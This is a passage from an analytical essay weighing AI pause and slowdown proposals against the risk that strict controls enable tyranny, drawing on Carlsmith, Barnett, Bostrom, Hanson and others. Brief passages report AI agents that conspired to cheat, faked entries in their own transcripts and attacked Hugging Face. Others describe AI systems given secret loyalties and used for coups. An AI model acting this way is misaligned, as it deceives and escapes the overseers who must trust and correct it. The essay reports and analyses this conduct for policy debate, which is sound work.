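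Carlsmith agrees that people underestimate what governments might do if frightened enough, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how long a halt could last. Over several decades, governments would change, some countries might withdraw, and hidden projects would benefit from better algorithms. If the halt would probably fail before anyone had produced the enhanced researchers, it would be reckless to give up ordinary alignment research. Someone sure that humanity survives only if a ban lasts for decades should put all their effort into it, but Carlsmith does not think anybody has grounds to be that sure.

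A similar disagreement concerns when to lift a ban. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. Carlsmith is wary of very demanding fixed standards, such as formal proof or near-total consensus, because other threats to humanity continue during a delay. He would instead weigh how much progress each further year of delay is likely to bring.

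Supporters of a pause also disagree about when to start. Many would rather wait, so that researchers have the most capable AI possible to help them during the pause. They also worry that an early pause would use up political support, or provoke a backlash if no danger appeared. Supporters of an early pause reply that governments can't stop at exactly the right moment, because development would continue while they agreed on terms and set up inspections. By the time everyone was confident that AI was dangerous, it might be too late to begin. A first pause would also leave people with working institutions and some experience of using them. Carlsmith adds that the spread of AI may make biological attacks easier, in which case a later pause would take place in a more dangerous world.

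The point about preparation is the strongest of these, but it mostly supports starting registers and inspections early, which a government could do now while still letting training continue. Nobody knows whether a pause today would make a later one more or less likely, or by how much.

### Why a race might not be a prisoner's dilemma

A company that slows down alone and wants to stay in front gains only as much time as its lead allows. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement about this problem. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort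 to develop the tools for a pause, but they did not ask for a pause itself.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused model training after the Hugging Face attack, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI. Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

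Carlsmith thinks this may make the problem look harder than it is. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. Country A expects a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and a 60 per cent chance if Country B does. If humanity survives, the country that built it first leads the world. If neither country rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10 per cent, and the surviving world is somewhere between one led by A and one led by B. Carlsmith chose these percentages to illustrate the logic, not as forecasts.

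He puts no values on the surviving worlds, but made-up ones help show what happens. Suppose A's government values extinction at 0, a world led by A at 100, a world led by B at 20, and the shared world at 60. B's government values the outcomes the same way, with the countries swapped. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The expected values for A are then:

| | B slows down | B rushes |
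|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 54 | 8 |
| **A rushes** | 50 | 29 |

If A and B both slow down, A has a 90 per cent chance of a world worth 60, an expected value of 54. If only A rushes, it has a 50 per cent chance of a world worth 100, an expected value of 50. So A should slow down if B does. If only B rushes, A has a 40 per cent chance of a world worth 20, an expected value of 8. If both rush, A's expected value is the average of 50 and 8, which is 29. So A should rush if B does.

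The game therefore has two stable outcomes. If both countries are slowing down, or both are racing, neither gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other. Each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a government that announces that its rival is bound to cheat may cause the race it predicts.

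With these values, A should still slow down only if it is at least 84 per cent sure that B will too, because it loses much more if it slows down and B cheats than if it races unnecessarily. Inspections could give A that confidence, which is why proposals for an agreement focus on them so heavily.

The result also depends on how much A values a world led by B. If that value is below about 11, rather than 20, and the value of a shared world stays halfway between those of a world led by A and one led by B, A should rush whatever B does, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. A government that considers its rival's rule hardly better than extinction will race even when it believes the warnings about AI.

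Carlsmith notes that the real game could be better or worse than the one he describes. Two rushed projects might fail for different reasons, in which case the second adds to the danger, and slowing down could be the best choice even against a rival that races. But a government that doesn't believe loss of control is a risk will rush regardless and will see no point in an agreement.

### What the extra time would be for

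Slowing down has to reduce the risk by a lot for this argument to work. If it brought the chance of extinction down only to 20 per cent, a shared world worth 60 would have an expected value of 48, and A would do better to rush alone. The threshold in this example is about 17 per cent. Whether slowing down is worthwhile therefore depends on what people would do with the extra time.

The usual answer is alignment research. If people did all of it, a slowdown might have to be very long, because human researchers are few and work slowly. Carlsmith puts more hope in large numbers of AI systems doing the research at high speed. The rules would then have to allow researchers to use capable models and a lot of compute, which a simple shutdown might not. Somebody would also have to make sure that the AI systems were not sabotaging the work or misreporting the results. That could be difficult, since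 the agents in the July incident faked entries in their own transcripts.

Human enhancement would take longer. Scientists would need to find a way to raise intelligence, apply it to people, and then wait for those people to solve alignment at the speed of a biological brain. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade even with help from AI. Copying the structure of a human brain into a computer would be faster once it was possible, since the copies could run quickly and in large numbers. But he thinks the technology is still far off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Enhanced humans might also try to seize power, for much the same reasons people fear AI might.

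Governments could also use the time to prepare institutions, by strengthening the agreement, improving how they make decisions, or planning for the other changes that advanced AI would bring. It is harder to say when this work is finished. Technical knowledge seldom gets worse during a pause, but Carlsmith points out that the distribution of power easily could. He thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and doubts that anyone could enforce such a decision, so he wants the time spent mainly on research that makes building it safer.

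Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would hold back alignment research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they test it and correct what goes wrong. A pause would limit alignment researchers to testing on GPT-4 or weaker models, which Belrose thought researchers could already align quite well. She compared this to the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when researchers had no general AI system to study. They mostly worked on theory and small experiments, and in her view achieved little and spread some misleading ideas. The methods that did help, such as training models on human ratings of their answers, also made the models more useful, so she doubted that alignment research could make good progress while work on capabilities was stopped.

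Supporters of a pause reply that researchers understand very little about the models they already have. One commenter on Belrose's essay thought GPT-4 alone could occupy hundreds of doctoral students for about five years. Few people have worked on the theory of alignment, so its poor record may be due more to how little work has been done than to the difficulty of the subject. If research did stall, governments could allow somewhat more capable models and continue from there.

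Events have also weakened the part of her argument that concerned GPT-4. A pause now would begin with far more capable systems, and the July incident shows that these have serious faults that researchers could study. Belrose had argued that the standard training method acts on everything inside a model and so would almost certainly remove a secret plan to do harm. Modern training nonetheless produced the agents that conspired to cheat, though METR did not investigate why.

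Her more general point still holds. At some stage researchers will probably have learned most of what they can from a given model, and methods that work on it may fail on a stronger one. This favours slow progress over an indefinite halt. It also creates a practical problem for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would let people run older models but ban research into better training methods. If alignment and capabilities are as closely connected as Belrose says, officials would have to decide, experiment by experiment, which work counted as safety research. She expected such approvals to slow the field substantially, as drug regulation slows medical research.

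## The case that strict controls risk permanent authoritarian rule

Belrose had another objection, which applies even to a pause that works. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she called a binding worldwide pause highly unlikely. If governments did manage one, she thought, the global institutions needed to enforce it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe in itself. For details, she referred readers to Matthew Barnett, who wrote for the same online debate.

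Critics who share this fear make claims of very different strength. Some think lasting controls would require tyranny, because nothing milder could enforce them. Others think strict controls would enable tyranny by giving someone a power they could abuse. A more modest claim is that controls would make tyranny somewhat more likely. This is the easiest claim to support, but it is true of almost any new government power, so it does little to show that controls are a mistake.

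### Why a lasting ban might need a police state

Barnett's essay defines an indefinite pause as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. He defines advanced AI as systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. In 2023 he put the chance of such a pause at between 10 and 50 per cent. He argued only against a long pause, and was unsure whether a brief one would do good or harm.

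Barnett starts from the premise that governments would probably extend a pause once it began. Many people who worry about AI fear a system that hides its intentions even under close examination. The law might require developers to prove that a system does not do this, and Barnett doubts that they could do so within decades. Meanwhile, unused chips would accumulate, so lifting the pause would look more dangerous every year. People who opposed AI for other reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs, could also campaign to keep the ban.

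The historical evidence for this premise is mixed. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. But Barnett also lists moratoriums that scientists or governments soon lifted, including the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research. A handful of chosen cases can't show how often pauses persist. Supporters of a moratorium provide better evidence for his premise. David Manheim, one such supporter, told Barnett that he wanted restrictions on any system that was not "pretty rigorously provably safe, forever". He would still have let research continue and allowed particular uses that experts judged safe. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also has no end date.

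Barnett's next premise is that countries would gain enormously by breaking the ban. He thinks a country that built advanced AI while the others held back might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He compares the problem to tax havens, which survive repeated international efforts to abolish them because each haven profits from staying open. His forecast of the gain is based on economic models in which AI substitutes for human workers, and nobody has yet been able to test it. The comparison with tax havens is also loose, because tax havens don't face military threats, while several proposals for slowing AI involve threats against data centres. Such threats are unlikely to reassure Barnett, who expects that creating a world authority might mean going to war with countries that refused to join.

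Barnett also argues that AI will become cheap to build. This is the best-measured of his premises, although nobody knows how long the trend will continue. Judging by the computing power of the human brain, he estimates that about 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's upper limit, should eventually be enough to train a human-level system. That much computing cost around $1 million in 2023. Enforcers would then have to watch a very large number of small groups, as well as the few companies that can afford frontier training today. Because better algorithms often come from small experiments and published ideas, he thinks governments could stop algorithmic progress only by suppressing "what is ordinarily considered free speech".

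He therefore concludes that a ban could plausibly last more than a few decades only under a global police state. He admits that this is uncertain. It is a prediction about enforcement, and no government has ever tried to enforce anything quite like such a ban.

Finally, Barnett expects the damage to outlast the ban. East and West Germany had similar political cultures before their division, yet decades after reunification East Germans are still substantially more likely to vote for socialist politicians. That is some evidence that a regime can shape people's attitudes long after it ends. But the example is far from a case of permanent authoritarian rule, since East Germans did get rid of their police state, helped by having a free and richer Germany next door. A world government would have no such neighbour, which is a better reason than voting patterns to fear that it might be permanent.

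Barnett would agree that an AI catastrophe was worse than a police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. But he wants strong evidence before anyone accepts a police state to avoid one, and in 2023 he did not think the evidence was strong enough. As a warning, he cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist in the First World War. Between 1945 and 1948, Russell argued for threatening Moscow with a nuclear strike unless it accepted a world government, because he thought nuclear annihilation would otherwise follow. He later changed his mind. The world's survival since then shows that annihilation was not inevitable, but not how likely it was.

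### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Barnett illustrates the police state he describes with a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

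Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could try to ban the research, but other scientists would rediscover the method. After bombs destroyed a few cities, the authorities would confiscate materials, raid homes, and perhaps execute offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario because the alternative is the collapse of society.

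Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

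Bostrom illustrates the most intensive policing with a world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send a continuous encrypted feed to AI systems, which look for suspicious activity. When they find some, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can send police or a drone. Bostrom estimates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Barnett quotes much of this passage but leaves out the safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI systems and people monitor the officers to prevent abuse. A government that wanted to abuse the system might remove these safeguards.

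Bostrom intends the tags for dangers that any individual could unleash. When the danger comes from states with strong reasons to attack or outpace each other, he thinks watching citizens might not help and could even worsen conflicts. States would then need effective global governance, such as an inspection regime, and Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might create this kind of danger. Frontier AI still mainly involves a few companies and two governments, so inspectors in data centres could do much of the enforcement without anyone wearing a tag. If a small group could one day build something equally dangerous on ordinary computers, AI would become more like the bomb made of glass and metal. Falling costs are therefore the most important premise in Barnett's argument.

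Bostrom himself acknowledges that better surveillance could help despots suppress rebellions and an intolerant majority impose its views. If a world government fell under a harmful ideology, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative, which could be "game over for political progress". He weighs these dangers against benefits such as less crime and fewer wars, but gives no overall verdict.

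### Power from the first day

Barnett argues that a ban becomes dangerous over decades, as AI gets cheaper and enforcement has to tighten. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* describes a danger that begins immediately. Its author, who played a leading role in advising the American government on export controls for AI chips, argues that whether slowing AI would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on how governments slow it. The author rejects the common view that a slowdown would achieve this with delay as the only downside.

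Whoever ran a strict regime over the world's compute would hold great power, because the controls would have to be severe and compute is so valuable. The essay says this would create a substantial risk of a permanent authoritarian society. It adds that the risk is higher during rapid democratic backsliding, when elected governments are weakening the institutions that restrain them, because politicians could more easily use the regime to make their power permanent. Keeping a pause short would therefore not prevent this if a leader could abuse the powers before it ended.

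The author thinks strict controls probably carry significantly greater risks than those they are meant to prevent. One supporter had compared the controls to taking bullets out of a revolver's cylinder, but the author thinks they would add bullets.

But the essay is short and does not explain how someone in charge of chips would become a ruler nobody could remove. The office that licensed chips could cut off the supply to a political opponent's business, inspect the business's data, and give the government's friends better AI than anyone else had. These powers would help an aspiring dictator, but voters, courts and soldiers could still resist. Resisting would be much harder if the dictator also controlled extremely capable AI. In this one respect, a halt might be safer than Plan A, which would allow far more capable AI.

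It also matters who would hold the power. The draft treaty gives both the United States and China a veto, so neither could control the world's compute alone. Inside each country, however, one government would keep the register and send the inspectors. In the United States, the Sanders bill would give a department head the kind of discretion that worries the essay's author. Courts and elections would still limit that official, and the danger depends heavily on whether they would continue to do so.

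According to the essay, a permanent authoritarian society could plausibly be worse than no future at all, because it could involve vast suffering and loss of liberty. If so, strict controls could do more harm than good even if they were more likely to prevent extinction than to cause tyranny. But permanent regimes could vary widely in cruelty, and many people would prefer life under a harsh government to human extinction. The essay does not say how likely the worst kind would be.

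Its author considers some export controls and identity checks on customers justifiable. The author objects to severe controls because chips, unlike uranium, have many ordinary uses, so such controls would intrude on a huge number of harmless users.

### Regulation that spreads

The economist Robin Hanson expects problems even from regulators who don't seek power. *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026) first objects to the word "pause", which suggests that researchers will soon find a solution and that governments will then relax the rules. Hanson sees little reason to expect a solution soon, so rules that stay in place for as long as regulators remain concerned could last a very long time.

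Strict controls would also spread. Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has been falling roughly tenfold a year, so more and more organisations can afford powerful AI. A regulator might begin with specialised chips and data centres, but would soon have to monitor other hardware. There is also no clear line between AI and other software. Regulatory agencies often expand slowly even when neither technology nor public opinion changes, and Hanson sees a real risk that an AI regulator would come to cover most computing.

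A possible answer is to regulate only the most powerful systems at any time and release older ones from the rules. Hanson thinks this might make sense if stronger systems could keep weaker ones in check. But if the rules held back the most powerful systems, other developers would catch up, and the regulator would have to supervise a growing number of organisations anyway.

He argues that enforcing such rules in many countries would in effect require a world government. Countries have hardly ever given global regulators the power to do more than scold or nudge. He adds that regulation tends to work best when it responds to specific harms in a stable industry, whereas AI regulation would respond to broad fears in a rapidly changing one. July's attack on Hugging Face had already given regulators a specific harm to point to, although it was tiny compared with the catastrophe people fear.

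An agency with authority over most software would be expensive, intrusive, and extremely useful to a government that wanted to spy on its opponents. But democracies already have intrusive agencies and have remained democracies. Hanson's objections are therefore good evidence that controls could enable tyranny, but much weaker evidence that they would lead to it.

Hanson agrees that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies, so his conclusion depends on how bad he thinks this problem is. In reply to a reader, he said he saw a low chance of AI killing all humans soon and would highly value a successful AI civilisation even if it contained no people. Supporters of a halt mostly reject both views, so they could accept everything he writes about regulators and still want the regulation.

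### Thiel and government by consent

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, puts his warning in religious terms. According to Reason (2025), he told a lecture audience that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires" and said they argue for world government in order to stop science.

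In the Hoover Institution's *Part II*, an interview, Thiel discusses the choice between Armageddon and a single world government. According to the Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II*, he compared the 1946 slogan "one world or none" with the religious question "Antichrist or Armageddon" and said his thesis was that "they're somehow the same". In Thiel's view, then, people who accept a world government to escape destruction may face a different catastrophe.

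Peter Thiel and Sam Wolfe developed the idea in an essay for the religious journal First Things in July 2026. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes their Antichrist as a benevolent administrator who talks about safety and uses existential risks to justify sweeping authority. They take the figure partly from a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist promises peace to the world. In Thiel's account, people who campaign about climate or AI help to build a tyranny without realising it.

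Lichtenberg points out that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. Palantir sells surveillance technology and benefits from light oversight, and the columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use Palantir's products. Thiel's financial interest is a reason to treat his argument with caution, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

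Thiel misdescribes Bostrom, who reached no conclusion about world government and discussed it as a way to make continued scientific progress safe. Readers who don't share Thiel's theology can still take from him the idea that a world regime might arise without conquest, because frightened people might ask for it.

### Would governments drop the ban first?

In the discussion of Barnett's essay, Zach Stein-Perlman replied most directly to the fear of a police state. He wrote that even if an indefinite pause would require global totalitarianism, people and governments would almost certainly prefer to end the pause. He found it hard to imagine Western countries agreeing to the kind of surveillance Bostrom described, or submitting to other countries that demanded it. He called global totalitarianism extremely unlikely and thought that pausing AI would increase the risk only slightly. He also expected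 most of the benefit of campaigning for a pause to come from policies short of an indefinite pause.

The claim that controls require tyranny has a serious problem, because the more certain it is that a ban needs a police state to survive, the more reason there is to expect the ban to fail. Barnett partly anticipated this point, writing that readers could take his objection either as doubt that an indefinite pause was feasible or as a warning about its consequences.

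A failing ban could still do harm. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to rent chips in countries outside the agreement, and the least cautious researchers to move to companies based there. Hostility between countries inside and outside the pause could lead to war. These are reasons to oppose a badly enforced ban, but they don't show that such a ban would end in permanent tyranny.

Barnett replied that totalitarianism is not an unusual form of government. About 26 per cent of the world's population lived in closed autocracies, and scholars had called some of the most influential states of the last century totalitarian. Governments had also grown enormously over two centuries, and Bostrom had noted a much longer trend from small bands to nation states and international organisations. Barnett could understand calling a totalitarian world government improbable, but not extremely unlikely.

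His examples show that totalitarian governments can arise in large and powerful countries, but not that one could govern the whole world or that it would last, since all of those states had foreign rivals. The trend towards larger political units is more relevant, but it has taken thousands of years and has not yet produced a world government.

Stein-Perlman's reply has a weakness too, because it assumes that people would see the choice clearly and be free to make it. They might instead accept stricter controls one step at a time, because each step looks small compared with the danger. Bostrom thinks societies could drift into almost total surveillance because it was convenient.

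A disaster could also change what people would accept. Bostrom imagines a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make, and he expects that the loss of a few great cities there would create strong support for the tags, and even for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Western refusal is much easier to predict before a catastrophe than after one. A leader who already controlled the country's compute might be able to keep the regime without anyone's agreement, as the "Draconian measures" essay warns.

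The critics' three claims depend on different conditions and apply to different designs:

| Claim | What it depends on | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting controls require tyranny | Small groups become able to build dangerous AI, and governments insist on stopping all of them | A fixed limit kept for decades, as the draft treaty might be |
| Strict controls enable tyranny | A government can use its registers, licences or off-switches against opponents, and nobody can stop it | Any strict regime from its first day, but less where independent bodies share the power |
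| Controls make tyranny somewhat likelier | Governments gain some information or authority that they would otherwise lack | Nearly all the designs, including reporting duties |

Buterin's soft pause and Plan A's slowdown are both designed to be temporary, so Barnett's argument about enforcement over many decades applies to neither unless governments extend them. Both could still give somebody power to abuse. Even Stein-Perlman accepts that a pause would raise the risk slightly, so he and Barnett disagree mainly about the size of the increase, which neither offered a way to measure.

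### What the critics would do instead

Hanson notes that societies usually deal with dangerous products through legal liability. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and no official has to decide who may own a chip. *Foom Liability*, a response to an earlier proposal of his, suggests requiring the most ambitious AI laboratories worldwide to carry insurance against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. ("Foom" is slang for AI that becomes powerful very rapidly.) The paper predicts that those who would have to pay would study the risks more carefully than politicians and bureaucrats.

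The author's first reaction, however, was that Hanson's plan amounted to a near-total ban. It could amount to one if insurers charged enough. If they charged too little, companies would go ahead, and no insurer could compensate anybody for human extinction. A worldwide insurance requirement would also face the problem that critics see in a pause, because a country could attract AI companies by not requiring the insurance.

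Barnett was sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance and to licences for deploying powerful AI, although he thought the details mattered too much for a firm opinion. Licences let a government decide who may offer a powerful system, so he accepts a fair amount of regulation while objecting to an indefinite worldwide halt.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit and recover from harm. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes export controls, licences to build powerful models and bans on releasing weights. They expect such restrictions to need "increasingly draconian measures" because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They add that if only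 a few companies could build advanced models, many products would share the same weaknesses and fewer researchers would have the access they need to study safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle, arguing that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count the belief in an AI catastrophe among these, and they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating its probability. They are less enthusiastic about liability than Hanson is, because it can be hard to prove what caused a harm and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful work.

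Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), gives three signs that a government has gone beyond normal policy: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as fairly modest by this standard, but not very effective at keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation, because they estimate that publicly available models are only a few months behind the best ones.

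They expect demands for government power to keep growing as AI improves, and ask people who want strong intervention where they would stop, for example whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict the movement of researchers. Scher and colleagues answer part of this in their draft treaty, which includes a research ban. The treaty's limits are at least public, so people can judge them before any government adopts them.

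Kapoor and Narayanan would spend the effort on defences that work whatever the source of an attack. Governments could use AI to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, and pay outside experts to report them. Against biological weapons, they could improve screening of synthetic DNA orders and track dangerous materials. These measures don't require a register of chips or a world authority, but they do require governments to pass laws, spend money and coordinate many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has not been good at that.

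These measures mostly address people who misuse AI and offer much less protection against a system that humans can't control, a risk Narayanan and Kapoor consider speculative. In 2025 they argued that people would give a system power over important tasks only after it had proved reliable in minor ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had given them that power.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that publishing models and making AI widely available would spread power and help defenders, but would also make a superintelligence harder to control if one arrived. They recommend moving cautiously in that direction for now and being ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. Changing course would be difficult, because no government can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

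## The case that unrestrained AI is the greater danger to freedom

If governments leave AI alone, companies and countries will go on racing to build superintelligence, and the winner might be able to rule without anybody's consent. People who hold this third position therefore compare the risk of tyranny by the authorities that enforce a slowdown with the risk of tyranny by whoever wins the race. Critics of strict controls usually compare those controls with the freedom that people in democracies have now.

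### Ruling without other people's help

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this dependence once it surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons development. They expect the most likely plotters to be leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

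*AI-enabled coups*, a summary by the research group Forethought, names three sources of risk. A leader could command a workforce of AI systems that obeys nobody else. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that would be hard to detect. A few people could have exclusive access to the abilities that a coup requires.

In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar explains how this might work in an army. Suppose a government replaces many soldiers with AI systems and trains them to obey the president instead of the law. A president who ordered human soldiers to close parliament would need many of them to comply, but the AI systems would carry out the order. Even if the government had trained its systems properly, a plotter might hack them, or the company that supplied them might have built in a secret loyalty, which could pass to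 later models when companies use AI to develop them. Not every unit would have to join in. Hadshar points out that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene.

Someone plotting a coup wouldn't necessarily need an existing army. The interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes two other routes. A private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on the government. The second route would look much like ordinary democratic backsliding, so people might not recognise it until late.

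Ordinary people also have influence because others need their work. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Hadshar fears that both constraints would weaken if AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, even in a country that still held elections.

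AI would also make surveillance cheaper. Secret police forces have had to pay people to watch others, which limits how many they can watch closely. Software could do most of that work, as it does in Bostrom's freedom-tag scheme. Hadshar warns that AI could improve surveillance, persuasion and other methods of control enough for small groups or authoritarian leaders to entrench their rule.

AI could also remove most of the things that brought down past dictatorships. An army of obedient machines would not change sides, and an economy that ran on AI could survive a general strike. A country far ahead in AI would have little to fear from foreign powers. The ruler would still die, but could leave the same AI systems to a successor. This explains how somebody might become impossible to remove, which the "Draconian measures" essay did not. On this account, the ruler's power comes much more from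 controlling very capable AI than from a register of chips.

These are predictions about armies and economies that don't yet exist, and Hadshar gives several reasons why power might stay spread out. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and armed forces may be cautious about autonomous weapons. Competition between companies could give everybody access to good AI. If progress doesn't speed up sharply, companies that fall behind could catch up. Somebody who seized one government would still be far from ruling the world.

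A coup of this kind also requires AI that does what its owner wants, so solving alignment would make one easier. A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Extreme power concentration*, considers this case and warns of states more stable and totalitarian than any before them. Extra time for alignment research would therefore do little for freedom unless people also used that time to limit what the owners of AI could do.

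### Models that companies keep to themselves

A few people already have sole use of the best AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

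Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the companies should stop training new models. Others wanted to keep frontier models internal and give outsiders access only through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

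Internal-only use would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals. It would also give a few executives abilities that no customer, rival or independent researcher could examine unless the company allowed it, which is the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about. Nothing in Mills's account suggests that anyone at either company plans to seize power, and the employees' main fear is that executives will put profit before safety. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but thinks the world is drifting towards letting a handful of companies decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. Konwinski would prefer a research commons with enough resources to compete with those companies.

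The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Releasing a model requires safeguards, interfaces and legal work, which slow a company's own AI research. New models may also provoke the public or the government as they replace more workers. Current sales matter less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first. As progress speeds up, a lead of a few months becomes a larger lead in ability.

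In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law to slow the process by which AI helps build better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would require the company to keep the model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it this way. The public version could refuse to do AI research, so that rivals could not use it to catch up.

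Patel argues that a company which doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let customers use a model certainly shouldn't let that model build its successor. This is persuasive if the concern is that a model might deceive its makers, but less so if the concern is misuse, because a company can choose which employees use a model internally, while a single malicious customer might be able to use it to start an epidemic.

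Compute controls could widen or narrow this gap. A rule that made releases harder without limiting training would give companies more reason to keep their strongest models to themselves. A cap on training runs or research compute would hold back internal models too.

### Plan A's claim to spread power

Plan A predicts that its slowdown would narrow the gaps between companies and between countries. Daniel Kokotajlo explains in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that companies would have to publish their methods and could not set off runaway progress, so those behind would catch up with the leader. Eventually many companies in several countries would sell AI of about the same quality. Each government would regulate its own companies, and other governments could check what it was doing.

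Kokotajlo compares the published information to the ingredient label on food. Companies would have to reveal what values they trained into their models, which should make a secret loyalty harder to hide. He thinks Americans also have a domestic reason to want such a deal. Nuclear weapons give a president little help against political opponents at home, but superintelligence would be useful in any political struggle.

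Séb Krier, a former AI policy adviser who has worked for the British government, thinks Plan A would mostly change who holds the power. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* reproduces and answers his criticism. Krier argues that states enabled past horrors far more often than businesses did. Plan A would give governments monitoring equipment in data centres and a way to shut down most training. He thinks its inspections would detect countries that broke the deal but not governments that abused it.

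The paper replies that an American president already has such powers. A president can use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry in the name of national defence, or block a company's sales through export controls. The paper argues that the monitoring would let the public and foreign governments see what Washington can already see.

The reply is stronger on information than on coercion. A president who took control of an AI company today would probably face a public fight and a court case, while officials under Plan A would have routine authority to stop dangerous research. Publicity would also protect Americans better than it would protect Chinese citizens. Krier doubts that the authors understand how the Chinese state works.

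In the discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of Plan A's authors accepted that the United States and China could start with it and then switch to a more authoritarian version, such as one with weaker privacy for AI users, but replied that other plans have the same problem and that Plan A at least puts frontier AI in more companies and countries. Milder rules would reduce this problem, however, because they would never give governments control over nearly all the world's AI chips.

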